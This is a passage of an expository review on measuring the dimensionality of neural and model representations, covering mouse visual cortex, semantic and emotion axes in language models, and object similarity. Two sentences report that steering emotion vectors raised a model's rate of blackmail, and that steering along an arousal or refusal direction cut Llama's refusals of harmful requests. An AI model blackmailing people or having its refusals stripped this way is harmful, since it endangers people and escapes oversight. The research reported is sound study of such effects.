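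Names for the leading dimensions can also mislead. In V1, the second dimension appeared to respond to aeroplanes and trains, the third to flowers in vases and the fourth to buildings like clock towers. V1 probably doesn't represent these categories. The researchers think it responds to simpler features, such as edge orientation, that happen to accompany those objects in this set of photographs.

### A nonlinear estimate for the mouse data

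A curved shape with few intrinsic dimensions can have a large linear dimension, as the grid-cell torus shows on a small scale. Fadanni and colleagues tested for this in data from one of the mice that Stringer and colleagues had recorded, using an estimator called the local full correlation integral (lFCI).

The estimator subtracts the mean from every activation and scales the result to length 1, which places the points on a sphere. It then calculates the fraction of pairs that lie within a given distance of each other, for a range of distances. On a circle, the distances between points vary widely, but in many dimensions random directions are nearly perpendicular, so almost all pairs are about √2 apart and the fraction rises sharply near that distance. The estimate is the dimension that best fits how the fraction rises with distance. Because the method uses all the pairs, it needs far fewer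 points than methods based on nearest neighbours.

Curvature inflates the estimate. For a rolled-up sheet, which is two-dimensional, the method gave 2.73. Fadanni and colleagues therefore applied it to small neighbourhoods, which are nearly flat. They discarded any neighbourhood whose centre of mass lay far from its points, a sign of bending, and any that fitted the expected curve badly. For the rolled-up sheet, the most common remaining estimate was 2.04. On simulated recordings with 40 hidden signals that combined linearly, the method gave 29, while TwoNN gave 6.5. With strong nonlinearity the method gave only 17, so its estimates can still be far too low.

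Before analysing the mouse data, they used cvPCA to keep the directions that held 99 percent of the variance related to the images. The mouse saw the 2,800 images in two recordings, and in two others it saw either 32 of the images or a striped pattern drifting in 32 directions.

| Estimate | 2,800 images | 32 images | 32 drifting patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components holding 95% of the variance | about 1,200 | 28 | 27 |
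| TwoNN | 55 and 30 | 13 | 17 |
| lFCI | 215 and 189 | about 20 | 12 |

Fadanni and colleagues summarise the full set as having about 150 dimensions. Their local estimates range widely, from roughly 110 to 245, and the participation ratio is about 140. For the 32 images, they report about 20 dimensions in their results and about 15 in their discussion. They detected no curvature in any of the recordings, so the high linear dimension doesn't seem to come from a low-dimensional shape that curves through many directions.

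An estimate of 150 is compatible with a spectrum that has no cut-off, because lFCI, like the participation ratio, depends mostly on the directions with large variance. A long tail of directions with small variance hardly affects the distances between points.

### The choice of stimuli

The estimates fell from about 150 to between 15 and 20 because the mouse saw fewer images. The 32 images came from the same collection, and the neurons' average responses to them can span at most 31 dimensions. For a true participation ratio of 140, the finite-sample formula of Chun and colleagues predicts an estimate of about 26 with 32 images, even if the neurons respond to each image exactly as before. A researcher with only the small set might have concluded that a couple of dozen axes were enough for mouse vision.

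The measured dimension depends on the kind of stimulus as well as the number of stimuli. Responses to the drifting patterns, which differed only in direction, had a participation ratio of about 5. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* reports that the dimension of V1 responses changed systematically with the complexity of the stimulus.

Direction is a single circular variable, so a smooth code for the drifting patterns should form a ring with an intrinsic dimension of 1, but lFCI gave an estimate of 12. Neighbouring directions were 11.25 degrees apart, which may be too coarse to reveal a ring that bends sharply. Noise within the components that cvPCA kept could also have raised the estimate.

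### Low-variance dimensions and behaviour

The brain may respond reliably to images along thousands of dimensions without people using all of them. If behaviour depends only on the leading, interpretable dimensions, an analysis that keeps a few axes may lose much of the brain's response but little that affects behaviour. If behaviour also depends on low-variance dimensions, the same analysis discards information that people use, and it is unsafe to choose axes by their variance or by how easy they are to name.

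Han, Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Behavioral relevance of high-dimensional neural representations*, tested whether people can perceive what the low-variance dimensions encode. They ran PCA on one person's fMRI responses from the middle of the ventral stream, a pathway involved in recognising objects. For each of 40 components among the first 100, they collected one group of images with extreme values on that component and another group chosen at random. They asked other people online which group's images were more similar to each other. They ran two experiments, each covering 20 components, with 80 and 74 participants respectively.

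For 18 of the 40 components, people chose the group with extreme values more often than chance. The 18 were spread over the whole range of ranks, although variance fell steeply with rank. The images for component 6 had an obvious theme of human and animal faces. The researchers could not identify a theme in the images for component 90, yet people still recognised them as the more similar group.

This result is evidence against keeping only the components that have names. It doesn't show that every component matters, because people did no better than chance on 22 of them. Either those 22 encode nothing people can perceive, or the test was too weak to detect what they encode. The first 100 components are also a small part of a spectrum that extends into the thousands.

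Gauthaman and colleagues correlated brain responses to objects with 66 interpretable dimensions that other researchers had derived from people's judgments of similarity. The correlations were strongest for the leading neural dimensions and fell rapidly with rank. This decline could mean that the later neural dimensions matter less to behaviour, or that the 66 interpretable dimensions leave out what the later ones encode.

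Han and colleagues' task shows that people can see a similarity that a component tracks, but it doesn't show that the brain uses that component to judge the similarity. The images might also resemble one another in ways that other components encode more strongly. Distinguishing these possibilities would require intervening on a single component, but fMRI can only record activity.

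## Semantic scales and emotion axes in language models

Researchers have both recorded and changed language models' activations to test an old idea from psychology, that a few axes capture much of the meaning of words. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and ugly–beautiful, a method called the semantic differential. Three components accounted for much of the variation across dozens of scales: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later studies found the same three components in many countries.

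### 301 words on 28 scales

Kozlowski and colleagues looked for this structure in the embedding matrices of language models, using kind–cruel and 27 other antonym axes. They compared the results with a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, in which about 24 people rated each word on each scale. Their main tests covered three Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Results for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models were similar but somewhat weaker.

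The words' positions on each axis correlated with the human ratings at about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. An axis accounts for about half the variance in the ratings at 0.7 but only 9 percent at 0.3, so the axes match human ratings much more closely for some of the 28 concepts than for others.

Many pairs of axes are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.05, but many others overlap, with cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. If people who call a thing "soft" also tend to call it "kind", the model's soft–hard and kind–cruel axes tend to point in similar directions. Across all pairs of scales, the cosine between the two axes correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between the human ratings on those scales.

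Kozlowski and colleagues then ran PCA on the table of 301 words by 28 projections. The first three components explained 40 to 55 percent of the variance, compared with 11 percent if the 28 scales had been uncorrelated. The first component was evaluation, with bad–good as its strongest scale in all three models. The second ran from words like "plain" and "slow" to words like "spicy" and "fiery". The researchers call it vibrancy because it doesn't match potency. The third roughly matched activity. They conclude that semantic associations in these models are relatively low-dimensional, and that features such as safe–unsafe may share a small subspace, which would make them easier to audit and control.

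### What PCA on projections can find

This PCA starts from 28 numbers per word, although each word's vector has more than a thousand. If w is a word's vector and the columns of D are the 28 axes, the projections are s = Dᵀw, and their covariance is

DᵀCD

where C is the covariance of the full word vectors. This matrix has 28 rows and 28 columns, so PCA can find at most 28 dimensions, however many the words occupy. If a word's grammatical tense lay along a direction perpendicular to all 28 axes, for example, the analysis could not detect it.

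Overlap between the chosen axes can also produce large leading components by itself. Suppose the word vectors have a variance of 1 in each of 1,000 uncorrelated dimensions. C is then the identity matrix, and DᵀCD is the matrix of cosines between the axes. If 27 axes form three groups of nine, with cosines of 0.3 within a group and 0 between groups, three eigenvalues are 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4 and the other 24 are 0.7. The first three components then account for 10.2/27, or 38 percent, of the variance. This is close to the figure for the real models, even though the word vectors vary equally along 1,000 dimensions.

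The 40 to 55 percent therefore describes the 28 scales and sets no upper limit on the dimension of the embeddings. It also depends on which scales the researchers kept, just as the dimension of smell depends on the list of odour words. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped 12 of the survey's 40 scales, some because they were too similar to others. Keeping the similar ones would probably have raised the share of variance that the leading components explain. Even among the 28 scales, three components leave 45 to 60 percent of the variance unexplained.

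A more direct way to test whether the scales are exhaustive would be to measure how much of the words' total variance lies within the span of the axes. If variance were equal in all directions, 28 axes in a 3,072-dimensional space would account for less than 1 percent of it. Real word vectors vary more in some directions than in others, so the true share could be much higher.

The overlap between the axes is still a substantive finding, because a thousand-dimensional space has room for 28 almost perpendicular concepts. The concepts could also have overlapped in a pattern unlike the human one.

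### Removing the overlap

Some researchers prefer to remove such overlaps, so that changing one concept affects others less. Whitening does this by multiplying every vector by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, so that the vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 percent. They take this as evidence that the overlap carries meaning, since human judgments of kindness and softness overlap too.

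The fall could also have occurred because whitening magnifies errors in low-variance directions. It multiplies a direction of variance 0.01 by ten and a direction of variance 100 by a tenth. An axis built from only ten word pairs probably contains many of these errors. Removing the overlap among the 28 axes while leaving the rest of the space unchanged would distinguish between the two explanations.

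### Side effects of moving along one axis

Moving a word a distance t along axis f changes its position on another axis g by

t · cos(f, g)

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether this geometry affects the model's answers. They moved each word's vector along one axis by 35 percent of its length and then restored its original length. They asked the model which of two antonyms it associated more with the word, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. For example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to choose "kind" over "cruel". Across pairs of axes, this side effect grew in proportion to the cosine between the axes. For the most closely aligned pairs, it averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest model. The effect was smaller in the two larger models but still clear.

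Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis on activations from layer 8 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 40 of a 70-billion-parameter one. This time they used 360 words and 32 scales. They averaged each word's activations over four prompts, such as a request to define the word. Correlations with human ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8.

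The first three components accounted for more than 70 percent of the variance in the projections. Kozlowski and Boutyline also ran PCA on the 32 axis vectors in the full activation space, where the first three components accounted for a little over 45 percent of the variance in the small model and 33 percent in the large one. Perpendicular axes would give 9 percent. The figure for projections is higher because it also reflects how the 360 words vary. If the words differ mostly along directions that many axes share, their projections will correlate more strongly than the overlap between the axes would suggest. The researchers point out that both analyses are limited to 32 columns.

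The three-dimensional subspace from the models closely matched the one from the human ratings, but of the individual components, only the first, evaluation, matched well. A researcher who assumed that the second component was potency would therefore have mislabelled it.

Kozlowski and Boutyline changed the models' internal activations only at the positions of the word being rated, so the steering could influence the answer only through that word's representation. Side effects again appeared and varied with the cosine between the axes. All steering effects, including those on the target scale, were about ten times weaker in the large model.

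### Valence and arousal in 171 emotions

Psychologists often describe emotions with two axes. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to activated. In the well-known circumplex model, emotions form a circle around these axes. For example, excitement is pleasant and activated, while sadness is unpleasant and calm.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, looked for these axes in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, sets out their procedure:

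1. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions.
2. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They left out the first 49 tokens of each story.
3. They subtracted the average over all emotions, which left one vector per emotion.
4. They removed the directions that held half the variance on emotionally neutral text, then ran PCA on the 171 vectors.

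The first component explained about 27 percent of the variance and the second about 14 percent. For the 45 emotions that had published human ratings, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. Steering with some of the emotion vectors raised the rate of misbehaviour such as blackmail, so the vectors affect the model's behaviour.

Hollowell applied the same procedure to Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, before any assistant training. The original stories were unpublished, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new set of the same size and design. The first two components explained 26.7 and 13.4 percent of the variance, almost the same as in Claude. The correlations were 0.72 for valence (95 percent interval 0.54 to 0.85) and 0.67 for arousal (0.48 to 0.80). The intervals were wide because there were only 45 emotions.

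Valence remained the first component when Hollowell varied the layer and the number of emotions, but arousal was much less stable. In the first half of the network, its correlation with the second component switched between positive and negative. With random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three cases, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. Hollowell therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated.

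Averaging the model's fixed word embeddings over the same stories, without running any layers, gave a correlation of 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. Much of the valence axis is therefore available from word choice alone, while the network computes most of the arousal axis in its layers.

The results also depend on the text used to elicit the emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on two sets of stories, one written by each model. Valence correlated strongly with the first component in every combination of model and story set. Arousal correlations peaked at 0.21 on Apertus's stories and 0.45 on Gemma's. Both models had higher arousal correlations on Gemma's stories, so the difference seems to come from the stories and not from whether a model was processing its own text.

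They also found that the direction for valence changes from layer to layer. In Gemma-4-E4B, the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed similar throughout the network, but the first component stopped tracking valence around layer 18. A valence axis from one layer may therefore measure something else in another layer.

### Axes fitted to the model's own ratings

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) chose their axes by regression. They took text samples labelled with 27 emotions and subtracted the average activation for neutral text from the average for each emotion. They then asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal from −1 to 1. Finally, they used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to find the combination of principal components that best predicted each set of ratings.

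In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component alone correlated with valence at up to 0.89, while no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. The fitted axes reached 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Replacing the model's ratings with human ones raised the arousal correlation to 0.95.

These correlations use the same 27 ratings that determined the axes, so they overstate how well the axes would predict ratings of new emotions. An ordinary regression on ten components of pure noise would reach a correlation of about √(10/26), or 0.62, with 27 ratings. Sun and colleagues also tested the axes on human ratings of 44,728 English words and found correlations of 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. The arousal axis therefore accounts for about 5 percent of the variance in the words' arousal ratings. The researchers suggest that arousal depends on context, which isolated words lack.

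Steering gave better evidence for the arousal axis. According to a separate scoring model, adding this axis to the activations raised the arousal of the generated text by up to 0.50 on a five-point scale and barely changed its valence. Steering towards either end of the valence axis also raised arousal, by 0.49 for one end and 0.22 for the other. This fits human ratings, in which very pleasant and very unpleasant words both tend to be arousing.

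The table lists the highest correlations with a single principal component. The Llama figures use the model's own ratings and the others use human ratings.

| Model | Emotions | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 31 | 171 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B | 171 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

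Models that process images as well as text show the same pattern. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), the first component correlated above 0.8 with human valence in 14 of 21 sets of emotion vectors, while the second correlated that strongly with arousal in only four. The first two components accounted for at least 60 percent of the variance in most sets. However, each set had only six emotions, which span at most five dimensions, so these two components would account for at least 40 percent in any case.

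### How much two axes leave out

In Gemma 2 27B, the valence and arousal components together account for 40 percent of the variance among the emotion vectors, and a third component accounts for another 11.6 percent. These shares limit the possible values of the participation ratio, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. The first three squares add up to 0.103. The ratio would be 9.7 if the remaining 48 percent of the variance were spread over very many components, which would add almost nothing to this sum, and 6.4 if it were as concentrated as possible, in components no larger than the third.

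The emotion vectors have about six to ten linear dimensions by this measure, which uses only the averages for the 171 emotions. Averaging 1,200 stories per emotion removes most of the variation between individual stories, and the list contains many near-synonyms, such as "afraid" and "scared", which add weight to the directions they share.

Researchers can also choose the number of dimensions in advance. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compressed about 8,000 SAE features for emotion words to three dimensions, using a method guided by the emotion labels. All three dimensions correlated with valence and arousal. But because the researchers fixed the number at three and the labels helped shape the space, the result doesn't show how many dimensions are needed to represent these features.

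### Seventeen dimensions for 20 emotions

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, report a much higher figure. They asked Gemma 2 9B to name the emotion in Reddit comments and saved the activations for comments it labelled correctly, which gave them enough comments for twenty emotions. They trained a linear classifier to tell each pair of emotions apart and used its accuracy on held-out comments as the distance between the two. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn these distances into a two-dimensional map.

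The map resembled a V, with neutral at the point and the pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Choi and Weber rotated and rescaled it to fit human ratings of valence and arousal as closely as possible. The fit was significantly better than with shuffled emotion labels in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma, 17 of 32 in Mistral 7B, and 34 of 80 in Llama 3 70B.

Yet the participation ratio of the distances was about 17 in Gemma, close to the maximum of 19 for 20 points. Choi and Weber call the spectrum diffuse and attribute this largely to noise and variation unrelated to emotion. They claim only that some axes stand out, not that the emotions have a fixed number of dimensions. In 16 of the 42 layers, the gap between the first and second eigenvalues was larger than chance would explain.

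They also tested for curvature by measuring distances along chains of neighbouring emotions instead of straight across the space. This clearly improved the one-dimensional map, where it unrolled the V into a line, but made little difference in two or more dimensions. They conclude that the space is "almost Euclidean" and that linear analysis remains adequate, even though the V shows some curvature.

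### Testing the figure of 17

Classifier accuracy is a poor measure of the distance between emotions because it can't exceed 100 percent. Once two emotions are far enough apart for a classifier to separate them perfectly, moving them farther apart doesn't raise the accuracy. If every pair is perfectly separable, all the distances are equal, and 20 equally distant points need 19 dimensions.

The calculation shows why. Classical multidimensional scaling converts the table of squared distances, D², into

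B = −½ J D² J

where J subtracts the mean from every row and column. The eigenvalues of B are the variances along the dimensions of the map, up to a constant factor. If all 20 points are a distance a apart, B has 19 eigenvalues of a²/2 and one of zero, so the participation ratio is 19 whatever the value of a.

Emotions that lie along a single line can give almost the same result. If 20 emotions sit at positions 1 to 20, and the comments for each scatter around its position with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best classifier separates neighbours 95 percent of the time and every other pair almost perfectly. These accuracies give a participation ratio of 18.7, even though the positions have only one dimension.

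A participation ratio of 17 is also compatible with a clear valence axis. Suppose ten emotions are pleasant and ten unpleasant, and the classifiers are right 93 percent of the time when telling apart two emotions from the same group and always right when the two come from different groups. The first dimension then corresponds exactly to valence, and its eigenvalue is 2.6 times as large as each of the others. Yet it holds only 12 percent of the variance, and the participation ratio is 17.2.

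Gemma's accuracies averaged above 90 percent in every layer, so its distances must have fallen within a narrow range. Keeping only the roughly 19 percent of comments that the model had labelled correctly probably made the emotions easier to separate. Sampling error adds further dimensions. The rarest emotion had 101 usable comments, which left about 40 for testing a pair. At 95 percent accuracy, that gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is large when most distances lie between 0.9 and 1.

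The bottom of the scale has a similar problem. A classifier that guesses is right half the time, so two emotions with identical activations would still be 0.5 apart. Choi and Weber also tried a rescaled distance, 2 × accuracy − 1, which is zero at chance, and the ratio stayed high. But rescaling doesn't remove the upper limit. In the example of emotions along a line, nearly all the distances would still be close to 1.

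None of this proves that Gemma's emotions have few dimensions, because 20 emotions that differed in 17 independent ways could produce the same accuracies. The evidence for curvature has a similar problem, since the distances between well-separated emotions would be nearly identical whether they lay on a line or a ring.

A distance without a ceiling would be more informative. Choi and Weber repeated their comparison with human ratings using the cosine distance between the average activations for each emotion, and again found broad alignment. Computing the participation ratio of those cosine distances would directly check the figure of 17. For now, Hollowell's results, which imply six to ten dimensions, are a better guide than that figure. They come from the emotion vectors themselves, though for a larger model and a different set of emotions.

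### Alignment with two axes

Choi and Weber measured the fit between their map and the human ratings as

R² = 1 − ‖aXR − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

where X holds the emotions' positions on the model's map, Y holds their human ratings, R is a rotation or reflection and a is a scaling factor. The denominator is the variance of the human ratings. R² is therefore the share of the human ratings that the map accounts for, and anything in the activations beyond the map's two dimensions has no effect on it. In the example with ten pleasant and ten unpleasant emotions, a two-dimensional map leaves out 83 percent of the variance in the model's distances, and it could still fit the human ratings well.

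A significant fit doesn't have to be close, either. For 17 emotions spread evenly in both dimensions, random maps have an average R² of about 0.09, and an R² of roughly 0.23 is significant at the 5 percent level. A map could therefore be significant while leaving three-quarters of the variance in the human ratings unexplained. The 36 layers also don't provide independent confirmation, because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

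Significant alignment is good evidence that valence, and less reliably arousal, can be read from the leading dimensions of these models, but it is no evidence that these two axes capture everything the models represent about emotion. Anger and fear are a counterexample. Llama 3.1 8B rated anger at −0.67 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and fear at −0.70 and 0.80, which puts them at almost the same point. Yet when Hollowell sorted Gemma's 171 emotion vectors into ten clusters, anger and fear formed separate groups, which were among the most stable of the ten.

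Directions outside the plane can also matter for behaviour. Sun and colleagues found that steering Llama along the arousal axis at a moderate strength lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 86.5 percent to about 59 percent. At the same strength, steering along a direction that other researchers had derived from refusals lowered the rate to 2 percent. That direction lies 86.5 degrees from the valence–arousal plane, so a researcher who recorded only valence and arousal would have missed almost all of it.

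## Object and colour similarity in people and in networks

In most research on objects, researchers collect similarity judgments, fit dimensions to them, and only then name the dimensions. Psychologists, by contrast, chose valence and arousal as axes long before anyone looked for them in a language model.

### Odd-one-out choices

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two, without having to name the property behind the choice. The third object affects which properties people use to compare the other two. For example, people may group a ladybird with a fire engine when the third object is a lemon, because both are red, but group the ladybird with a dog when the dog replaces the lemon, because both are animals.

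*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million such choices, made by 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects. These objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the choices cover fewer than one in 200 of them.

The method for fitting dimensions comes from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019). Every object i has a list of weights xᵢ, one for each dimension, and the similarity of two objects is the dot product Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ. The probability that a person pairs i with j, and so rejects k, is

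p(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

Suppose the dimensions are "animal", "red" and "vehicle", and the weights are (2, 0, 0) for a dog, (1, 1, 0) for a ladybird and (0, 1, 2) for a fire engine. The dog and ladybird have a similarity of 2, the ladybird and fire engine 1, and the dog and fire engine 0. The model predicts that 67 percent of people will pick the fire engine as the odd one out, 24 percent the dog and 9 percent the ladybird. If a lemon with no weight on any of the three dimensions replaces the dog, the model predicts that 58 percent will pair the ladybird with the fire engine.

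A computer starts from random weights and adjusts them to minimise

−Σ log p(observed choice) + λ Σ |x|

The first term is small when the model predicts people's choices well. The second penalises weights in proportion to their size, which pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Each object therefore keeps only a few properties, and unneeded dimensions end up with zero weight for every object. As in the factorisation of odour ratings, no weight may be negative. Rotating all the weight lists together would leave every dot product unchanged, so only the penalty and the ban on negative weights single out particular axes.

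### Between 30 and 66 dimensions

An earlier set of 1.46 million choices had given 49 dimensions. From subsets of those data, Hebart and colleagues predicted that the count would reach about 66.5 with 4.5 to 5 million choices and level off near 67.5. The most reproducible of 72 fits to the full set, each from a different random start, had 66 dimensions. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones. "Plant-related" and "green", for example, had been a single dimension.

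The 17 extra dimensions didn't improve the overall predictions. The model with 49 dimensions predicted 64.6 percent of held-out choices and the model with 66 predicted 64.1 percent, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. Because people disagree, no single set of weights could predict more than about 68 percent. The larger dataset did improve predictions of similarity within a category, where finer distinctions matter. One person's repeated choices agreed 86 percent of the time, so some of the disagreement between people probably reflects stable differences that a shared set of dimensions leaves out. That figure may be too high, though, because the repeats came only 16 to 20 trials later and people may have remembered their answers.

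A different method found about half as many dimensions in the same 4.70 million choices. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, first turned the choices into a table of similarities:

sᵢⱼ = (cᵢⱼ + 1) / (mᵢⱼ + 2)

Here mᵢⱼ is the number of triplets that contained both objects, and cᵢⱼ is the number in which people paired them. The researchers then approximated the table as WWᵀ, where W has one row per object, one column per dimension and no negative entries. They chose the number of columns by how well W predicted held-out similarities, as with MDS.

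Hiding entries of a similarity table is a weaker test than it sounds, because the entries depend on one another. With one dimension, each similarity is the product of two objects' weights, so s₃₄ = s₁₃s₂₄/s₁₂ and three visible entries determine a fourth. A model can then score well on hidden entries without predicting anything new, which favours too many dimensions. Mahner and colleagues therefore left so many entries out of the fit that the rest could not determine the hidden ones.

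This procedure selected 35 dimensions, which predicted 63.97 percent of held-out choices, compared with 64.12 percent for the published 66. Both models' similarities correlated at 0.90 with separate human ratings of 48 objects. In simulations, the procedure recovered the true number of dimensions more accurately than parallel analysis, but it had an advantage because the simulated tables came from the same kind of non-negative model that it fits.

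The 31 additional dimensions might be noise, or they might capture distinctions too rare to affect overall accuracy. The second explanation is plausible because the larger dataset helped within categories. Comparing the two models on within-category judgments would help show which explanation is right.

The number of dimensions also depends on the items and the cut-off. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) applied PCA to the published weights for 128 objects and found that 30 components were needed to explain 95 percent of the variance. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, a similar task with 600 images of materials gave 36 dimensions. All of these numbers are far above the two or three axes that many analyses start from, though none of them is the dimension of human object perception.

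### The same task for a vision network

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, ran the odd-one-out task on VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They recorded the 4,096 activations in its second-to-last layer for 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects. For each of 20 million triplets, they treated the pair with the largest dot product as the network's choice.

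They then fitted the human and network choices separately with *VICE* (2022), a later version of the sparse method. They started with 150 dimensions and removed those on which fewer than five objects had a weight clearly above zero. This left 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The similar counts are weak evidence of a shared structure, because two systems can have the same number of dimensions without sharing any of them.

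Naming the dimensions was the last step. For each network dimension, twelve people looked at a grid of 30 images, with the highest-scoring at the top, and wrote up to five labels. For the human dimensions, the researchers reused the labels people had given to the most similar dimensions in the earlier set of 49.

Many of the network's dimensions were easy to name, such as food, technology, roundness, greenness and stringiness, and three checks seemed to confirm the names. Heat maps showed that the relevant parts of an image raised its score on a dimension. Images generated to maximise a dimension fitted its label. When the researchers changed an object's colour, shape or background, the scores mostly changed as expected from the labels.

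In a direct comparison, however, the network's dimensions differed from people's. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from which source, rated each one as visual, semantic (about what the object is), mixed or unclear. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while far more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same bias. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

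The best-matched pairs of human and network dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, which leaves 36 percent of the variance unshared, and most pairs matched less well. In one pair, the human dimension was consistently high for animals, but the network's was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and some natural objects. A label written from a few dozen images can easily miss such exceptions. Heat maps and generated images can miss them too, because both start from images that score highly.

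Mahner and colleagues also removed the fitted dimensions one at a time and recalculated the predicted choices for 10 million triplets. Semantic dimensions mattered most for the human choices, while visual or mixed dimensions mattered most for the network's choices. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons. Agreement in behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a network has the same axes as people. The removals changed the fitted model of the choices, not VGG-16 itself, so they don't show which directions the network's later layer uses.

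### Enough dimensions for one task

Other researchers start from a network's activations and ask how few dimensions can predict what people do. Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2023), in *Extracting Low-Dimensional Psychological Representations from Convolutional Neural Networks*, used VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16 whose second-to-last layer also has 4,096 units. They reduced each image's activation f to a few numbers with a matrix W and predicted the human similarity rating as

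ŝᵢⱼ = (Wfᵢ) · (Wfⱼ)

They trained W separately on six sets of 120 images (animals, vehicles, fruits, vegetables, furniture and a mixture), using people's ratings of every pair within each set. Accuracy on held-out images improved little beyond 10 to 20 dimensions. For animals, six dimensions explained about 60 percent of the variance in the ratings, nearly as much as the 64 percent that 64 dimensions explained.

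This result concerns the ratings, because training W keeps only the directions that help to predict them. If VGG-19 had 4,096 independent dimensions and people compared animals on only six of them, W would need just six. When Jha and colleagues applied PCA to the activations, the variance was spread over many more components, with no early levelling off. The leading components were also not the most useful for predicting the ratings. With 64 dimensions each, PCA explained 47 percent of the variance in the animal ratings and the trained projection explained 64 percent.

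Jha and colleagues argue that the network's representation is highly redundant, because a few dimensions were again enough when they replaced the human ratings with similarities computed from the network's own activations. But the leading directions count for more in these similarities than in the activations. In the earlier example of one eigenvalue of 10 and ninety of 0.1, the first component holds 53 percent of the variance in the activations. The sum of squared dot products depends on the squares of the eigenvalues, so the same component accounts for 100/100.9, or 99 percent, of that sum. A model can therefore reproduce nearly all the similarities while missing almost half of the variance in the activations. The 70 dimensions of VGG-16 call for the same caution, because the 84 percent of variance they account for is in the similarities between images, not in the activations.

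A projection trained on one set of images predicted ratings in the other sets poorly. For sorting images into 100 categories, fewer than ten dimensions preserved accuracy to within 1 percent on one collection, but a more varied collection required 64 dimensions.

Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026), in *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, measured the effect of the task more systematically. In their data, people saw a reference image and two alternatives and chose the alternative closer to the reference. Their model represents each image as a cloud of possible impressions in a space of N dimensions, because the same image doesn't always produce the same response. It draws one point from each of the three clouds and picks the alternative whose point is nearer to the reference's. The researchers fitted the model for increasing values of N and recorded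 the smallest N that reached 95 percent of its best above-chance performance.

In two of the datasets, BAPPS and PieAPP, the images differed in distortions such as blur and compression, while in the third, NIGHTS, they differed in content and layout. The model's inputs were the images' activations from CORnet-S, a vision network whose four blocks correspond roughly to successive areas of the primate visual system.

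| Block of CORnet-S | N for BAPPS | N for PieAPP | N for NIGHTS | Best accuracy on NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 74.7% |
| V2 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 79.3% |
| V4 | 4 | 8 | 48 | 85.5% |
| IT | 6 | 14 | 96 | 85.3% |

People can thus appear to use three dimensions or 96, depending on what they compare. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people construct a different perceptual space for each kind of task. The two lower rows suggest a more cautious reading for NIGHTS, since the V4 features match the accuracy of the IT features with half as many dimensions. The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on which features the researchers started from.

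The 95 percent rule also leaves out small contributions. On BAPPS, people disagree with each other so often that the best model matched their judgments only 68.8 percent of the time, and the rule stops counting dimensions at 67.9 percent. It therefore misses any dimension that adds less than the remaining 0.9 points.

### Colour names and perceived colour

Colour has an agreed set of dimensions against which to check a network, whereas objects do not. The standard colour space, CIE-LAB, has three coordinates: lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow. Distances in it roughly match how different two colours look, and a distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable.

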